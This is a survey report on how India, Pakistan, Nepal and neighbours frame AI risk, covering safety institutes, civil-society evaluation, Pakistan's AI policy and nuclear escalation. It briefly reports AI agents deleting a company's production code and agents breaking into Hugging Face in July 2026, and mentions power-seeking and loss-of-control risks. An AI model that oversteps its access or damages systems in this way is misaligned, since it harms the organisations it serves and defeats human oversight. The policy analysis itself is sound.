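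Multiplying an agent's error rate by the number of steps in a task gives the number of mistakes to expect. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong will make one mistake, on average, in a task of 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That is a problem even for an agent that books flights, but Mohanty worries more about mistakes that spread and cannot be undone. One executive told him about agents that had deleted a company's entire production code. Using retail banking as his example, Mohanty describes failures escalating through five levels: harm to an individual, business disruption, harm to society, danger to national security and instability between countries.

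In this threat model, ordinary errors are enough to cause harm, provided there are many agents and they can act on bank accounts and servers. The agents need not have goals that conflict with their users' goals, which is what worries many alignment researchers. Mohanty lists "value alignment" among his unresolved issues, but he means whether an agent will always act in its user's interest, which is closer to a lawyer's question about a broker than to a worry about AI takeover. The practitioners he interviewed disagreed about how much autonomy agents already had. One said that humans were "very much in charge", while another said that agents were already setting their own goals.

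The July incident, in which agents broke into Hugging Face, fits Mohanty's forecast about agents interacting. It does not fit his emphasis on error, because the problem was that the agents were competent.

His remedies are also softer than the ones Ravindran would propose in September. He wants frontier companies and large deployers to make voluntary commitments, which independent bodies would verify. AI safety institutes would lead work on standards for identifying which agent did what, and developers would build agents so that others can trace their actions. The remedies may be softer partly because most of the fifteen listed interviewees worked for companies that build, sell or use AI, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These interviewees know how agents work, and they also have an interest in keeping the commitments voluntary.

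### Testing where people use the system

Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research group Digital Futures Lab, focuses more on the clinic or government office that uses a model than on the laboratory that trains it. In *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (Aneja, 2026), she first objects to how India measures success. Officials count users, sectors and languages, but those numbers do not show whether a system works or what new weaknesses it creates. A system that does well enough under competent supervision can do serious harm where supervision is thin, and supervision is often thinnest in the places where India hopes AI will make up for weak institutions.

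Aneja's second objection is to dependence. India has many models for particular fields and languages, but almost all of them are built on models from a handful of American laboratories. Dependence exists in many industries, and Aneja objects to it only when the buyer cannot negotiate the terms.

Independent evaluation is part of Aneja's answer to both. Evaluators can show how a system performs in Indian settings, and the government can then refuse one that falls short. She would enforce this through public procurement, because the Indian state is one of the country's largest buyers of AI. Contracts would require proof that a system works in Indian languages, evidence that it is safe where officials will use it, and continued monitoring where the stakes are high. She thinks India can exercise sovereignty by choosing, on its own terms, among models that others have built.

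Setting procurement rules is cheaper than building a frontier model and could start with the next tender. But the rules cover only what the state buys, so they would not protect a teenager who confides in a foreign chatbot or govern a developer's internal tests. They also work only if suppliers want the contract enough to accept the conditions. That is reasonable to expect in a market of India's size, but a much smaller country that copied the rules might find no bidders.

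Aneja acknowledges that the testing tools are poor. She cites a review of 445 benchmarks (the standard tests for language models). Only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models, and about half were presented as measuring something abstract, such as "harmlessness", that they did not define. Local tests can have the same faults as foreign ones, so moving testing to India would not by itself make it reliable.

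The best-known examples supporting the argument that laboratories miss real harms come from outside India. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch of a research network in New Delhi in February 2026. Aneja said there that groups close to the people using AI can find risks "invisible to lab-based evaluations", and she named health care, education, the courts and government as places where AI was arriving fast. Other speakers gave concrete cases. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation described a pregnant woman in Malawi who tells an advice service that her waters have broken. Translated literally into English, her words mean she has thrown away water, and a model that misses the idiom will not send her to a clinic. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, warned that a farming assistant with a male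 voice could make things worse in a community with high levels of violence against women. She said something similar had happened with internet services.

Sibande's example shows why an English benchmark would miss the error. Chair's example is a different kind of risk, since the model could answer every question correctly and still cause trouble. But both speakers work on sub-Saharan Africa, and neither gave figures on how often such harms occur. Their examples show that these harms can happen, and the network now wants to find out how often Indian clinics, courts and farms encounter them.

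### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

The network launched on 20 February 2026, during India's AI summit. Its five founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI in Madras, ITS Rio in Brazil, the International Innovation Corps and the Global Center on AI Governance. None is based in North Africa or in a South Asian country other than India, though the wider membership covers Asia, Africa and Latin America.

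Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and, it seems, the Indian data organisation Karya;
- a classification of harms related to gender, to support a database of incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI;
- better methods of evaluation, with ITS Rio, starting with effects on jobs;
- an assessment of whether language models and other generative tools help doctors and other health workers.

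Nobody in the network plans to test whether a model can break into a bank or help somebody make a pathogen. This division of labour is sensible, since such tests need access and specialists that civil society groups do not have, while a laboratory in London is unlikely to study a clinic in Bihar. But it works only if somebody else runs those tests on India's behalf.

At the launch, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, described the biggest practical difficulty. She said careful evaluation with a local community takes time, there are thousands of languages and perhaps millions of cultural settings, and the work has to be repeated because systems change after release. Ravindran said several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and around the United Nations, and he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing.

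Abhishek Singh, who spoke for the government's IndiaAI Mission, promised the network "all necessary support", and Aneja said how much it meant to work so closely with the mission. The mission also pays for Indian models and promotes their use, so the network may at some point have to publish evaluations of those models that the mission does not like. How it handles that will be a better test of its independence than what its members said at the launch.

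Digital Futures Lab's most ambitious plan is a Global South AI Safety Report. In a May newsletter, *Announcing the Global South AI Safety Report* (2026), the group said it aims to publish the first edition before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. Kalika Bali, a researcher at Microsoft, and Vukosi Marivate co-chair the report. It will cover how AI is spreading, which harms depend on local conditions, where existing safety frameworks fall short and what infrastructure safety requires. The findings will also be turned into "targeted global advocacy".

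So the organisers already expect, probably rightly, that the existing frameworks will fall short, and they intend to campaign on the results. Readers of the first edition should look for cases where an existing framework worked well, because a report that finds none would be less convincing. Bali, a Microsoft researcher and co-chair, knows the field from the inside, but her employer sells the kind of systems that the report will examine.

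### What is a safety institute for?

Policy institutes in Delhi debated a national AI safety institute for most of 2024, before the government announced one. By June, Britain's institute had tested five models, and ten countries and the EU had agreed to build an international network. That month, in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, written for Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued that an Indian institute would bring expertise into government and keep India in the international discussion. They expected companies to support it, because a state that can test AI has less need for burdensome rules and other countries might accept its test results.

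Three months later, Chaudhuri (2024), in *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, described two camps on whether India should have an AI safety institute. The first thought an Indian institute would help stop rich countries from writing the world's safety standards alone, and could inspire other countries to follow. The second, made up of industry representatives and some policymakers, feared it would add another bureaucracy to a field already crowded with ministries. Some of them asked whether India was considering an institute only because the West wanted it to.

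Rudra Chaudhuri, who had listened to both camps as director of Carnegie India, proposed an alternative that "does not even need to be called an institute". It would be based at a leading technical university or an incubator for social projects, well away from regulation. It would offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on farming, water or health, from Kenya and Nauru as well as Germany and the United States, and would adapt open-source models to local data. The idea is attractive, but most of it is a development programme, and it would do little to help anyone find out whether a new model was dangerous.

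*India's AI Safety Institute* (Sahiba, 2024) stayed closer to the usual idea of an institute. Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a Delhi think tank, wanted the institute to test systems, set standards, advise ministries and companies, and concentrate on applications in industries such as health care, finance and logistics. She favoured a central hub with spokes representing start-ups, large companies, universities, civil society and government, and wanted good funding and leading researchers on the staff. Of these proposals, the government clearly adopted only the hub and spokes.

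In a brief for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another Delhi think tank, Anulekha Nandi (2025) addressed the same gap by focusing on auditing. She argued that India was overlooking the need for a profession of AI auditors. In her view, existing laws and technical tools are of little use without people who know how to audit an AI system, standards for them to audit against, and rules on when an auditor is legally liable for mistakes. She noted that India's telecommunications department already has a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems, and proposed building it into regular audits. In September 2025, eight months after the safety institute was announced, she still described it as a proposal.

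The Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University in Delhi has compared AI safety institutes to find lessons for new ones. Its report *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* covers eleven existing or planned bodies, including those of India, Brazil, Kenya and China. A companion report, *Operationalising AI Safety*, treats safety as a social as well as a technical matter, to be managed throughout a system's life.

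Participants in the 2024 debate said little about dangerous capabilities. They cared about standards, trade, India's say in international decisions and harms from applications. That focus was reasonable while models could do little damage by themselves, and it probably helps explain the institute's choice of projects.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 shifted the discussion to access. Anthropic said the model had found serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. By 18 May, *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026), part of an ORF series, was arguing for a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States. Chaudhuri had earlier wanted a laboratory for farming and water, but was now concerned with whether India could get the most capable American models at all.

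Ravindran had the same worry in June. The tools that find software weaknesses can also repair them, so whoever gets them first can patch their software before an attacker strikes. India has to rely on someone else's frontier model to do this. He doubted that Indian models were capable of it yet, since their developers had concentrated on other uses, and advised against waiting for them. He thought India should try to join the two countries that control such models, and could use its large market as leverage. He said he had no good answer to what a fair arrangement would look like.

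Concern about dependence therefore leads Indian experts to ask for quite different things. Aneja wants the power to refuse a foreign model, while Chaudhuri wants guaranteed access to one. A government could pursue both, but the two goals conflict in a negotiation because a buyer who urgently needs a product cannot credibly threaten to refuse it.

### Those who start from catastrophe

Few Indian publications put catastrophic risk first, and even some that seem likely to do so have other priorities. Heramb Podar of Encode India, part of an international youth organisation, is the lead author of *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, 2025), whose eleven authors include one from Bangladesh. Its five objectives are safety institutes in the Global South, a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, responsible use of AI for development, protection of human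 rights, and less bias in language and culture. Extinction and loss of control are not among them. The paper addresses the governments of rich countries and asks them to study the obstacles to new safety institutes within six months.

Two of Podar and colleagues' arguments do bear on catastrophe. They fear that AI companies will move to wherever the rules are weakest and export their risks, as rich countries did in the 1980s and 1990s when they shipped toxic waste to poor countries with weaker environmental laws. The Basel Convention later brought such shipments under international control. They also argue that poor supervision in one country can create problems for many others. In 2008, contaminated milk powder from China harmed more than 300,000 children, and 24 countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia banned the products.

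The milk scandal turned out to be the better comparison for 2026. OpenAI ran its test itself rather than seeking out a country with weak rules. It supervised the test badly, and the consequences spread to a company that serves developers everywhere. Podar and colleagues use the scandal to explain why rich countries should help poor ones regulate, but it is at least as good an argument for letting India ask questions about supervision in California.

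*Oppenheimer’s Lesson for the Age of AI*, an essay in the Indian business publication Founding Fuel, discusses extinction more directly. The writer compares the danger from extremely intelligent AI with climate change and nuclear war, and thinks leaders deny all three in much the same way. A senior policymaker had told the writer that there was "no reason to worry" about catastrophic AI risks. A remark from one unnamed official is weak evidence of the government's view, though it would be consistent with the 2025 list of risks, which has only a single line on loss of control.

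By August 2026, Founding Fuel was covering a more immediate danger. *How Rogue AI Agents Could Blindside India* (2026) warns business leaders that India is deploying autonomous systems quickly and asks whether its ability to govern them is keeping up. Before the July attack, Vandith Pamuru of the Indian School of Business (ISB) was already discussing self-improving AI and the limits of letting companies supervise themselves in ISB's *Who Should Decide When AI Is Too Risky?* (2026).

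Some strategic thinkers treat loss of control over AI as one national security issue among others. *India's AI Gambit*, from the Indian security think tank NatStrat, recommends both practical procedures for "out of control" AI systems and at least doubling India's 38,000 public chips by 2028. This combination makes sense for a country that worries more about being left without the technology than about its own laboratories. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) likewise thought that adoption and its consequences were India's more immediate concern.

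### Training and technical research

Almost all of this is policy work. Much less is public about Indians who study how to align models, examine their inner workings or contain agents. The Centre for Responsible AI is one of the obvious places to train such researchers, yet Mohanty's papers for it cover self-regulation, governance in South Asia and the policy side of agents. No public body seems to count how many people in India have trained for technical safety work through universities, fellowships and student groups, or to record who paid for it. Singh asked Ravindran whether the next dollar should go to alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or governance, and Ravindran chose governance.

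One technical project, ASTRA (AI Safety, Trust, and Risk Assessments), does include the risks that alignment researchers worry about. It is a database of 37 types of risk set in an Indian context. In a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Trustworthy AI Foundations and Practical Pathways*, ASTRA's developers defined risk as the likelihood of a bad outcome combined with its severity. They argued that foreign frameworks miss difficulties such as India's many languages and poor internet connections. They separate social risks, such as bias against speakers of some languages, from frontier risks that are hard to observe, such as systems that seek power and act autonomously.

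A database like this helps an auditor remember what to look for, but it cannot measure how often a model behaves badly. The definition is hardest to apply to frontier risks. Airlines can estimate the likelihood of engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that seek power, so a low likelihood score might only mean that nobody has looked for this behavior.

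The shared tools that researchers would need are also short of money. Ravindran's working group at the February summit proposed a Trusted AI Commons, a public collection of benchmarks and testing methods for countries with few resources. He told Singh that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, but that it did not receive enough funding to develop anything new. For now it will collect what others have made.

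India has few specialists, so the same people work across several of its institutions. Ravindran heads the Madras centre, led the committee on the national guidelines, chaired the summit's working group on safety, advises the new network and sits on the United Nations scientific panel. Mohanty wrote for Carnegie India, drafted the guidelines, and then wrote about agents for Ravindran's centre. The view that safety depends on local conditions appears in the guidelines and in the work of the centre and the network, but this agreement partly reflects the overlap in people and so carries less weight than agreement among independent groups would. A change of mind can also spread quickly in such a small group, so Ravindran's shift between June and September may matter more for Indian policy than a single newspaper article normally would.

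## Which civilian risks do Pakistan, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal put first?

Pakistan's government puts cyberattacks, misuse of personal data, biased decisions and disinformation first. Its best-organised critics agree about most of those dangers but see the government itself as another. There is much less evidence on Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal, too little to say which risks any of them puts first.

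### What the Pakistani government worries about

Pakistan's federal cabinet approved the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* on 29 July 2025. The policy is mainly a plan for catching up in AI. Five of its six pillars cover research funding, training and public awareness, the use of AI in industry and government, computing infrastructure, and foreign partnerships. The other, "Secure AI Ecosystem", is mainly about risk.

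Pakistan's AI policy gives inconsistent deadlines for training one million people in AI. Newspapers and campaigners usually cite 2030, which fits the main text's rate of 200,000 people a year for five years, but the table of actions at the end gives 2027. Other targets are also inconsistent. One clause sets a target of 20 companies benefiting from a regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial of new products) by 2027, and another sets it at 50. The numbers are probably best read as ambitions.

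In a single sentence, the ministry introduces risks that range from cyber threats and data misuse to biased decisions and "unintended consequences in high-stake applications". Its remedies include human oversight of critical systems, a public register of the AI the state uses, outside audits, and penalties for breaking the rules. On generative AI, which produces text and images, the ministry worries about disinformation, privacy breaches, copyright and students' use of it.

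The ministry does not mention loss of control, or frontier models by that name. The closest it comes is clause 3.2(c), which would mandate evaluations and impact assessments of "high-impact AI systems, like advanced models" throughout their life. Taken literally, this is stronger than anything in India's non-binding guidelines. But the ministry does not define "high-impact" or "advanced", say who would run the evaluations, or list what they should look for. A model could pass a test for bias and still be very good at hacking into banks' computer systems. The indicators for measuring progress on this pillar include data breaches, awareness campaigns and the number of organisations with ethical AI practices, but none counts evaluations.

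New bodies would do most of the work. An AI Council, chaired by the IT minister, would direct the policy, and an implementation cell in the ministry would run it from day to day. Centres of Excellence in several cities would do research and training with money from a National AI Fund. An AI Directorate, the main regulator for AI, would write the rules on responsible use. The ministry wants to put the directorate inside a data protection commission, but when the policy came out, parliament had still not passed the data protection bill that the commission depends on.

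Progress since then looks slow. *New toy, old system* (Sheikh, 2026) reports that by August 2026 another new agency, the Pakistan Digital Authority, was advertising for an adviser to help set up standards and oversight. *Pakistan lacks resources, mechanisms to achieve its ambitious AI plans* (IANS, 2026) reports that the AI Council did not yet exist in September. This second report is weak evidence because IANS is an Indian news agency relaying another outlet's report about a rival country, but it fits Sheikh's account.

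Nearly all of the money Pakistan has announced for AI has also yet to arrive. Dunya News' *Pakistan plans Rs283b AI ecosystem programme* (2026) reports that the government proposed Rs185 million for the programme's first year, or about 0.07% of the Rs283 billion total. Radio Pakistan's *Govt implementing national AI ecosystem, Senate informed* (2026) reports that a minister told the Senate in October that the government had announced $1 billion of investment in AI by 2030, which is roughly the same total at recent exchange rates.

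### The Digital Rights Foundation reads the policy

The Digital Rights Foundation (DRF), a women-led nonprofit that has worked on online freedoms since 2013, published its response to the policy within weeks. The response, *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), reviews the policy clause by clause, then compares it with the EU's AI Act and texts from UNESCO, the OECD and the Council of Europe.

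Their main objection is that the ministry doesn't sort AI systems by risk. The EU's law has four tiers, from minimal to unacceptable risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk ones. Pakistan's ministry asks for human oversight in "high-risk scenarios" but does not say which scenarios those are, so a police force could decide for itself that its new system does not qualify.

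The second objection is about redress for people harmed by AI. Suppose an official turns down someone's claim partly because of an AI system's error. DRF points out that the policy does not establish who would be liable, whether the person could demand an explanation, or where they could appeal. The ministry mentions "redress" in its clause on audits, but only as something a future framework should contain.

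DRF also complains that the ministry left civil society out of the core consultation. This is consistent with the ministry's list of committee members, which includes officials, academics and people from industry but no rights organisation. The AI Council is to have one expert from civil society and one from citizen advocacy groups, but the policy sets out no process for choosing them.

One of the ministry's ethical aims is to preserve Pakistan's "cultural identity" and promote "local narratives". DRF fears that officials could use these vague terms to justify censorship. It has the same worry about giving the AI Directorate a role in dealing with "fake news". It also warns that AI tools for detecting threats to computer networks could come to be used for mass surveillance if no law limits them.

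DRF's thirteen recommendations include a national AI law modelled on the EU's, a ban on using people's faces or personal data for surveillance without their consent, and an AI Council independent of the state. DRF also wants the makers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation so that others can judge how they trained and tested a model. The documentation would also be useful to anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, though DRF asks for it because of concerns about discrimination and privacy.

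### What journalists and students told DRF

In December 2025 DRF followed up with a study of how people experience these technologies. In *Emerging Technologies in Pakistan*, Khan (2025) reports on 11 focus groups held between May and August with 43 journalists and 36 students from six regions. Seven of the groups met online because of flight restrictions and security problems. Sixty participants also answered a voluntary survey, and Khan interviewed four experts.

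In the survey, 65% were concerned about loss of privacy, 63% about disinformation and 50% about censorship that uses AI. Job losses (42%) and bias (40%) came next. Most respondents (72%) expected AI to have both good and bad effects on the media and freedom of expression, and only two people expected purely bad ones.

These figures come from 60 volunteers in two occupations who had just spent a session discussing AI and free speech, so they are weak evidence of what farmers or factory workers think. None of the seven concerns in the results is about catastrophe or loss of control, so the survey doesn't measure how much the participants worried about either.

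Khan's threat model is roughly that police buy systems that recognise faces or predict crime, while no data protection law limits what they collect and no independent body checks how often the systems are wrong. Officers can then pick out people at a protest, or arrest the wrong person, and the victim has nowhere to complain. Once people expect this, some stop protesting or publishing.

The first part is already happening in Pakistan. In October 2025, police in Karachi reported their first arrest using facial recognition, and the provincial government approved more than 4,700 additional cameras for the city. Police in Punjab have a face-matching system that draws on over 18 million records, including driving licences. Khan found no public risk assessment for any of these projects. The evidence for the later steps comes mostly from abroad, such as from protests in Hong Kong.

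The participants seemed less focused on surveillance than Khan is. "State or corporate surveillance" came last of the seven concerns, at 27%. Some probably counted it under loss of privacy, and people in Pakistan may have good reasons not to tick a box about state surveillance. Still, the emphasis on the police comes partly from DRF rather than the participants.

The participants were more specific about harm to women. A student from Swat, in the north-west, said people there had circulated deepfakes of women who were not even online. A journalist from Gilgit-Baltistan described a fake image of a female politician spread by her opponents. The police arrested the man who made it, but many people who saw it never learned it was fake. Another journalist said the police were reluctant to act on such cases unless the woman was important. Sheikh, a gender policy analyst, argues that misuse of AI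 will hurt some people more than others in a country where reputation and gender affect how harshly institutions treat a person.

A journalist in Peshawar said that people were using AI-generated videos in the conflict between Sunni Muslims and members of Pakistan's Shia minority in Kurram, near the Afghan border. The conflict has killed hundreds. If the journalist is right, this is the most serious harm in the study, but it is one man's statement, and Khan does not identify a video or an attack that followed from one. *Pakistan's AI policy lacks enforceable safeguards to protect rights* (2026), The News' January article on the study, nevertheless presented the claim as a "real-world" example of disinformation making sectarian violence worse.

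Facial recognition is not advanced AI in the sense used by the *International AI Safety Report*, and Khan's argument about policing does not depend on frontier models. Concerns about general-purpose systems are mainly about deepfakes and chatbots. One woman in Peshawar worried that if people use ChatGPT as a therapist, someone could later use what they typed as evidence that they were mentally unstable. More capable models would also make surveillance cheaper, since they could read more messages than any police force has the staff to read.

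### A law that nobody trusts the state to write

DRF's two studies differ on regulation. In August, DRF wanted a law modelled on the EU's. In December, Khan warned against transplanting foreign rules, and at a meeting in January DRF's founder, Nighat Dad, said that Pakistan should not "copy-paste Global North regulations", as The News reported. These positions could be reconciled by borrowing the idea of risk tiers and writing the rest locally, but DRF has not explained which parts of the European law it would keep.

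Several participants in the focus groups thought a comprehensive law would be premature, and others feared that the government would use it to control speech. They had in mind the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016, which Khan says lets officials block content on vague grounds. Regulation is a hard question because Pakistanis harmed by AI need a stronger state to get redress, but the country's journalists may not want the state to have more power.

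Khan's solution is to restrict the state's own use of AI. She proposes a moratorium on real-time facial recognition, predictive policing and automated content filtering until safeguards and judicial oversight are in place. Public bodies would have to publish a human rights assessment before using AI in areas such as policing, and "people's councils" with binding powers would review high-risk systems. The moratorium is the most practical of these proposals because it needs no new expertise, but it would require the police to stop using tools they have already bought. The January meeting, which officials from two ministries and the telecoms regulator attended, endorsed human rights assessments and the data protection law. The list of priorities published in The News did not include the moratorium.

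### The case for testing capable models

*AI guardrails* (2026), an opinion piece in Dawn by a technology founder, makes the clearest Pakistani argument for mandatory safety tests. It assumes that Pakistan will not build a frontier model soon and will keep adapting foreign ones. In its example, a farmer in Punjab has paid his debts in cash for thirty years, but a model trained on Western data rejects his loan application because he has no credit history.

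The more unusual part of the piece is about Pakistani developers building products on the open-weight models Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. The writer supports this but warns that these models have easily exploited weaknesses. If one fails through fraud, error or manipulation, nobody has a duty to report it, and it is unclear who is liable. She therefore wants enforceable national standards, with baseline tests for bias, safety and fit with local conditions in finance, health care and public services.

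This is more feasible than it may sound because some models are free to download. A university in Lahore cannot examine an American company's unreleased model, but it can download Qwen today and test it for as long as it likes, including in Urdu or Punjabi. The proposal would still miss some risks. A criminal who downloads the same model will not submit it for testing, and testing whether a lending app treats farmers fairly does not show whether the underlying model can write malware.

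*Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* (Hussain, 2026) makes a Pakistani case against trusting the safety argument too readily. Hussain writes that the disclosures of July 2026 look like a carefully sequenced publicity campaign by OpenAI and Anthropic, which want rules that only large companies can afford. The events do not support this, since Hugging Face went public first and OpenAI's own account made the company look careless. Hussain also relies heavily on a New York Post story and on a Chinese analyst who is hostile to Anthropic.

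Hussain's argument about costs is stronger, and it holds even if there is no plot. Once the leading companies define what counts as safe, open-source projects and foreign newcomers find it hardest to comply. A Pakistani start-up that had to pay for a full safety evaluation might close. Limiting the tests to a few high-stakes industries, as the writer in Dawn suggests, would reduce that problem.

Catastrophic risk appears in the Pakistani press, though the government's policy omits it. In Geo News' *AI and SI* (2026), Javaid Laghari, a former head of the country's Higher Education Commission, cites Bill Gates's warning that AI in the wrong hands could cause as many as a billion deaths. He also cites Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Laghari notes that this is Hubinger's own judgement and not an established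 probability. He describes the July break-in as evidence that such warnings are "no longer entirely theoretical".

Laghari concludes that Pakistan cannot stay out of AI development. He argues that rich countries can afford to develop AI and control its risks at the same time, while Pakistan cannot, but that a country that only consumes other people's technology will become dependent on them. If he is right about the danger, though, the decisions that matter most for Pakistanis are being made in California, and the better teaching of critical thinking he recommends to universities will have little effect on those decisions.

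The Express Tribune's *Balancing AI risks* (2026) is closer to the government's view. The editorial says AI is neither humanity's greatest invention nor its greatest threat. Its list of dangers includes deepfakes, child abuse images, phishing, cyberattacks and mass-produced falsehoods. The newspaper published it twelve days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

### The case for depending less on foreign models

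*The High Stakes of Pakistan’s Push for AI Sovereignty* (Umer 2026) gives the fullest version of the dependence argument. Fahad Umer, a clinician who works on medical AI at Aga Khan University Hospital in Karachi, warns that a foreign supplier could degrade or cut off its service during a political dispute, after hospitals and banks have come to rely on it. He also warns of "asymmetric visibility", meaning that the supplier knows more than Pakistan does about how Pakistanis use the system and where its weak points are.

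Umer does not think Pakistan should try to match the most advanced AI models. The country's AI computing capacity is concentrated in one Karachi data centre with roughly 3,000 GPUs, less than a tenth of India's public pool. He recommends distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that Pakistan can run the small model on its own machines. He cites Berkeley researchers who recreated an OpenAI reasoning model for $450, and a Stanford team that spent less than $50.

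Those prices are misleading because they cover only the last stage of training. Both teams started from Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained at far greater expense. Distillation would still deal with Umer's two dangers, because nobody can switch off a model that Pakistan has downloaded or watch how Pakistanis use it. But Pakistan would depend on foreign companies for the next model and inherit any faults in the current one.

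Some of the people in DRF's focus groups disliked the Western bias of foreign chatbots but also saw a problem with local ones. According to Khan, a student in Islamabad said a Pakistani-made chatbot "will say what our government wants it to say". The government treats local technology as protection from foreign control, but this student saw a foreign model as also offering some protection from the government.

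### Who works on alignment?

Pakistanis who work on alignment are hard to find. Several of the country's universities have AI centres, but the new national hub at LUMS, a private university in Lahore, is typical of their priorities. It has a Gates Foundation grant and will start with the health of mothers and newborns. There may well be more interest in alignment than is visible, since a student reading group without a website would be easy to miss, and a search within Pakistan would not find Pakistanis who do this work at foreign universities.

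Nepal, though much smaller, does have an organised group, AI Safety Nepal. It has been raising money on Manifund, a site for funding small projects, to run what it calls the country's first fellowship in AI safety. Students and professionals would work through a standard international curriculum in groups of five over five weeks, and three to five promising projects would then get three months of mentoring. The budget is about $11,000, most of which had not yet been raised when the appeal was online. The founder, Yunika Bajracharya, works on measuring alignment failures, and one of the organisers, Anju Chhetri, studies how to interpret machine learning models and make them more robust.

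The group wants Nepal to have people who understand the subject well enough to advise the government on AI policy. That aim puts it much closer to alignment research in Britain and the United States than to DRF. Its reading material comes from that research community, so the group is better evidence that these ideas spread to Nepal than that Nepalis developed them independently.

### Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal

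None of this shows what the Nepali government fears, and a small fellowship does not represent Nepal's civil society. Nepal's cabinet approved a national AI policy in August 2025, and Sri Lanka produced a draft national strategy in 2024. Only those documents could settle which risks the two governments put first, and they may not resemble Pakistan's.

According to IANS, Bangladesh was still finalising its policy in September 2026, and the draft had gone through visible consultation and assessment. If so, one of DRF's main complaints about Pakistan does not apply to Bangladesh. But IANS brings this up only to make Pakistan look worse, and it does not report which risks the draft names or what Bangladeshi organisations said about it.

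All three countries rely on foreign AI, so it would be natural for them to worry about dependence. This is a guess, though, as none of their governments states that worry in this evidence.

### How Pakistan differs from India

The Indian and Pakistani governments both want AI mainly for growth and give most of their attention to harms that people already suffer. (Pakistan's debate about nuclear and military AI is largely separate.) They differ more on advanced AI. India's guidelines at least mention loss of control, which Pakistan's policy does not. India also has an AI Safety Institute, though a limited one, and Pakistan's policy does not create an equivalent.

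India could argue in 2025 that its existing laws were enough partly because it had a data protection act. Pakistan had no such act, so its critics repeatedly raise that gap before they discuss more unusual risks.

The critics also want different things from their governments. Ravindran and Aneja work closely with the Indian government and want it to get better at testing AI, while DRF wants to limit what the Pakistani government can do with AI. This difference comes partly from comparing technologists with a rights organisation, and an Indian group that campaigns against facial recognition might sound much like DRF.

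Finally, the governments of India and Pakistan are looking to different countries for AI rules and technology. Indian experts have argued for guaranteed access to the best American models. Pakistan has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization, a China-led body based in Shanghai, as Radio Pakistan reported in October 2026. Pakistan may also choose Chinese models, since the open-weight models its developers already use are largely Chinese.

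## Why do nuclear and military dangers weigh so heavily in South Asia?

India and Pakistan are neighbours with nuclear weapons, and they fought each other as recently as May 2025. Most accounts of AI catastrophe have to explain how an AI system would kill a very large number of people. In South Asia, weapons that could do this already exist, and strategists mainly ask whether AI makes someone more likely to use them by mistake. Pakistan's arsenal alone could reach about 200 warheads by the late 2020s, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025).

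### How a crisis could go wrong

In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, Sahar Khan (2026) writes that the danger starts in the conventional forces, and that AI does not yet run nuclear launch systems in India or Pakistan. Khan is a security analyst who has spent much of her career at Washington think tanks, but institutes in Lahore and Islamabad have much the same concerns.

The Indian and Pakistani militaries are both adding AI to their surveillance. Software that combines satellite images, drone video and pattern recognition makes it easier to find mobile targets, including missile launchers. If Pakistani commanders believe that India can find their launchers and air bases, they may fear losing them in the first hours of a war and feel pressure to act early, even if India's software works poorly.

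Then a drone crosses the border and nobody knows who launched it, or a radar mistakes one object for another. An automated air-defence system classifies the object, and the commander has seconds to check the classification. People under pressure tend to trust a machine's output, a habit known as automation bias. The commander fires, and the other side sees an unprovoked attack and may retaliate before politicians can stop it.

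False information can enter at any point. India's official policy is not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan's doctrine allows early use. An Indian general who heard a forged recording of a Pakistani nuclear alert would therefore have some reason to believe it.

Islamabad and New Delhi are only about 700 kilometres apart, so leaders would have little time to decide whether a missile warning is real. Ignoring air resistance, the powered climb and the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path would cover a distance R in √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 700 kilometres, that is about 380 seconds, or a little over six minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile between Russia and the United States. In those six minutes, operators would have to detect the launch, decide that it is real and reach a leader, who would then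 have to decide what to do.

AI indirectly reduces the time leaders have to react. Missiles fly no faster, but when one side can find and strike targets faster, the other side has to react faster too. Asia Times draws this warning from the recent war between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which AI systems helped planners strike thousands of targets within days. But AI could also give leaders more time to think. If software sorts radar data in one minute instead of three, they gain two minutes. Writers on South Asia tend to give this benefit less attention than it deserves.

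### Which failures need advanced AI?

Much of this could happen without advanced AI, or without any AI. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that crashed in Pakistan's Punjab province, and AI was not involved. Radars misidentified objects long before machine learning, and a tired operator can trust any automated display too much, a tendency called automation bias.

Tracking mobile launchers depends on specialised machine learning, such as a model that spots missile trucks in satellite images. The AI companies' safety frameworks would normally not apply to such a model, because it is not a general-purpose system. Forging audio requires generative AI, but not the newest models.

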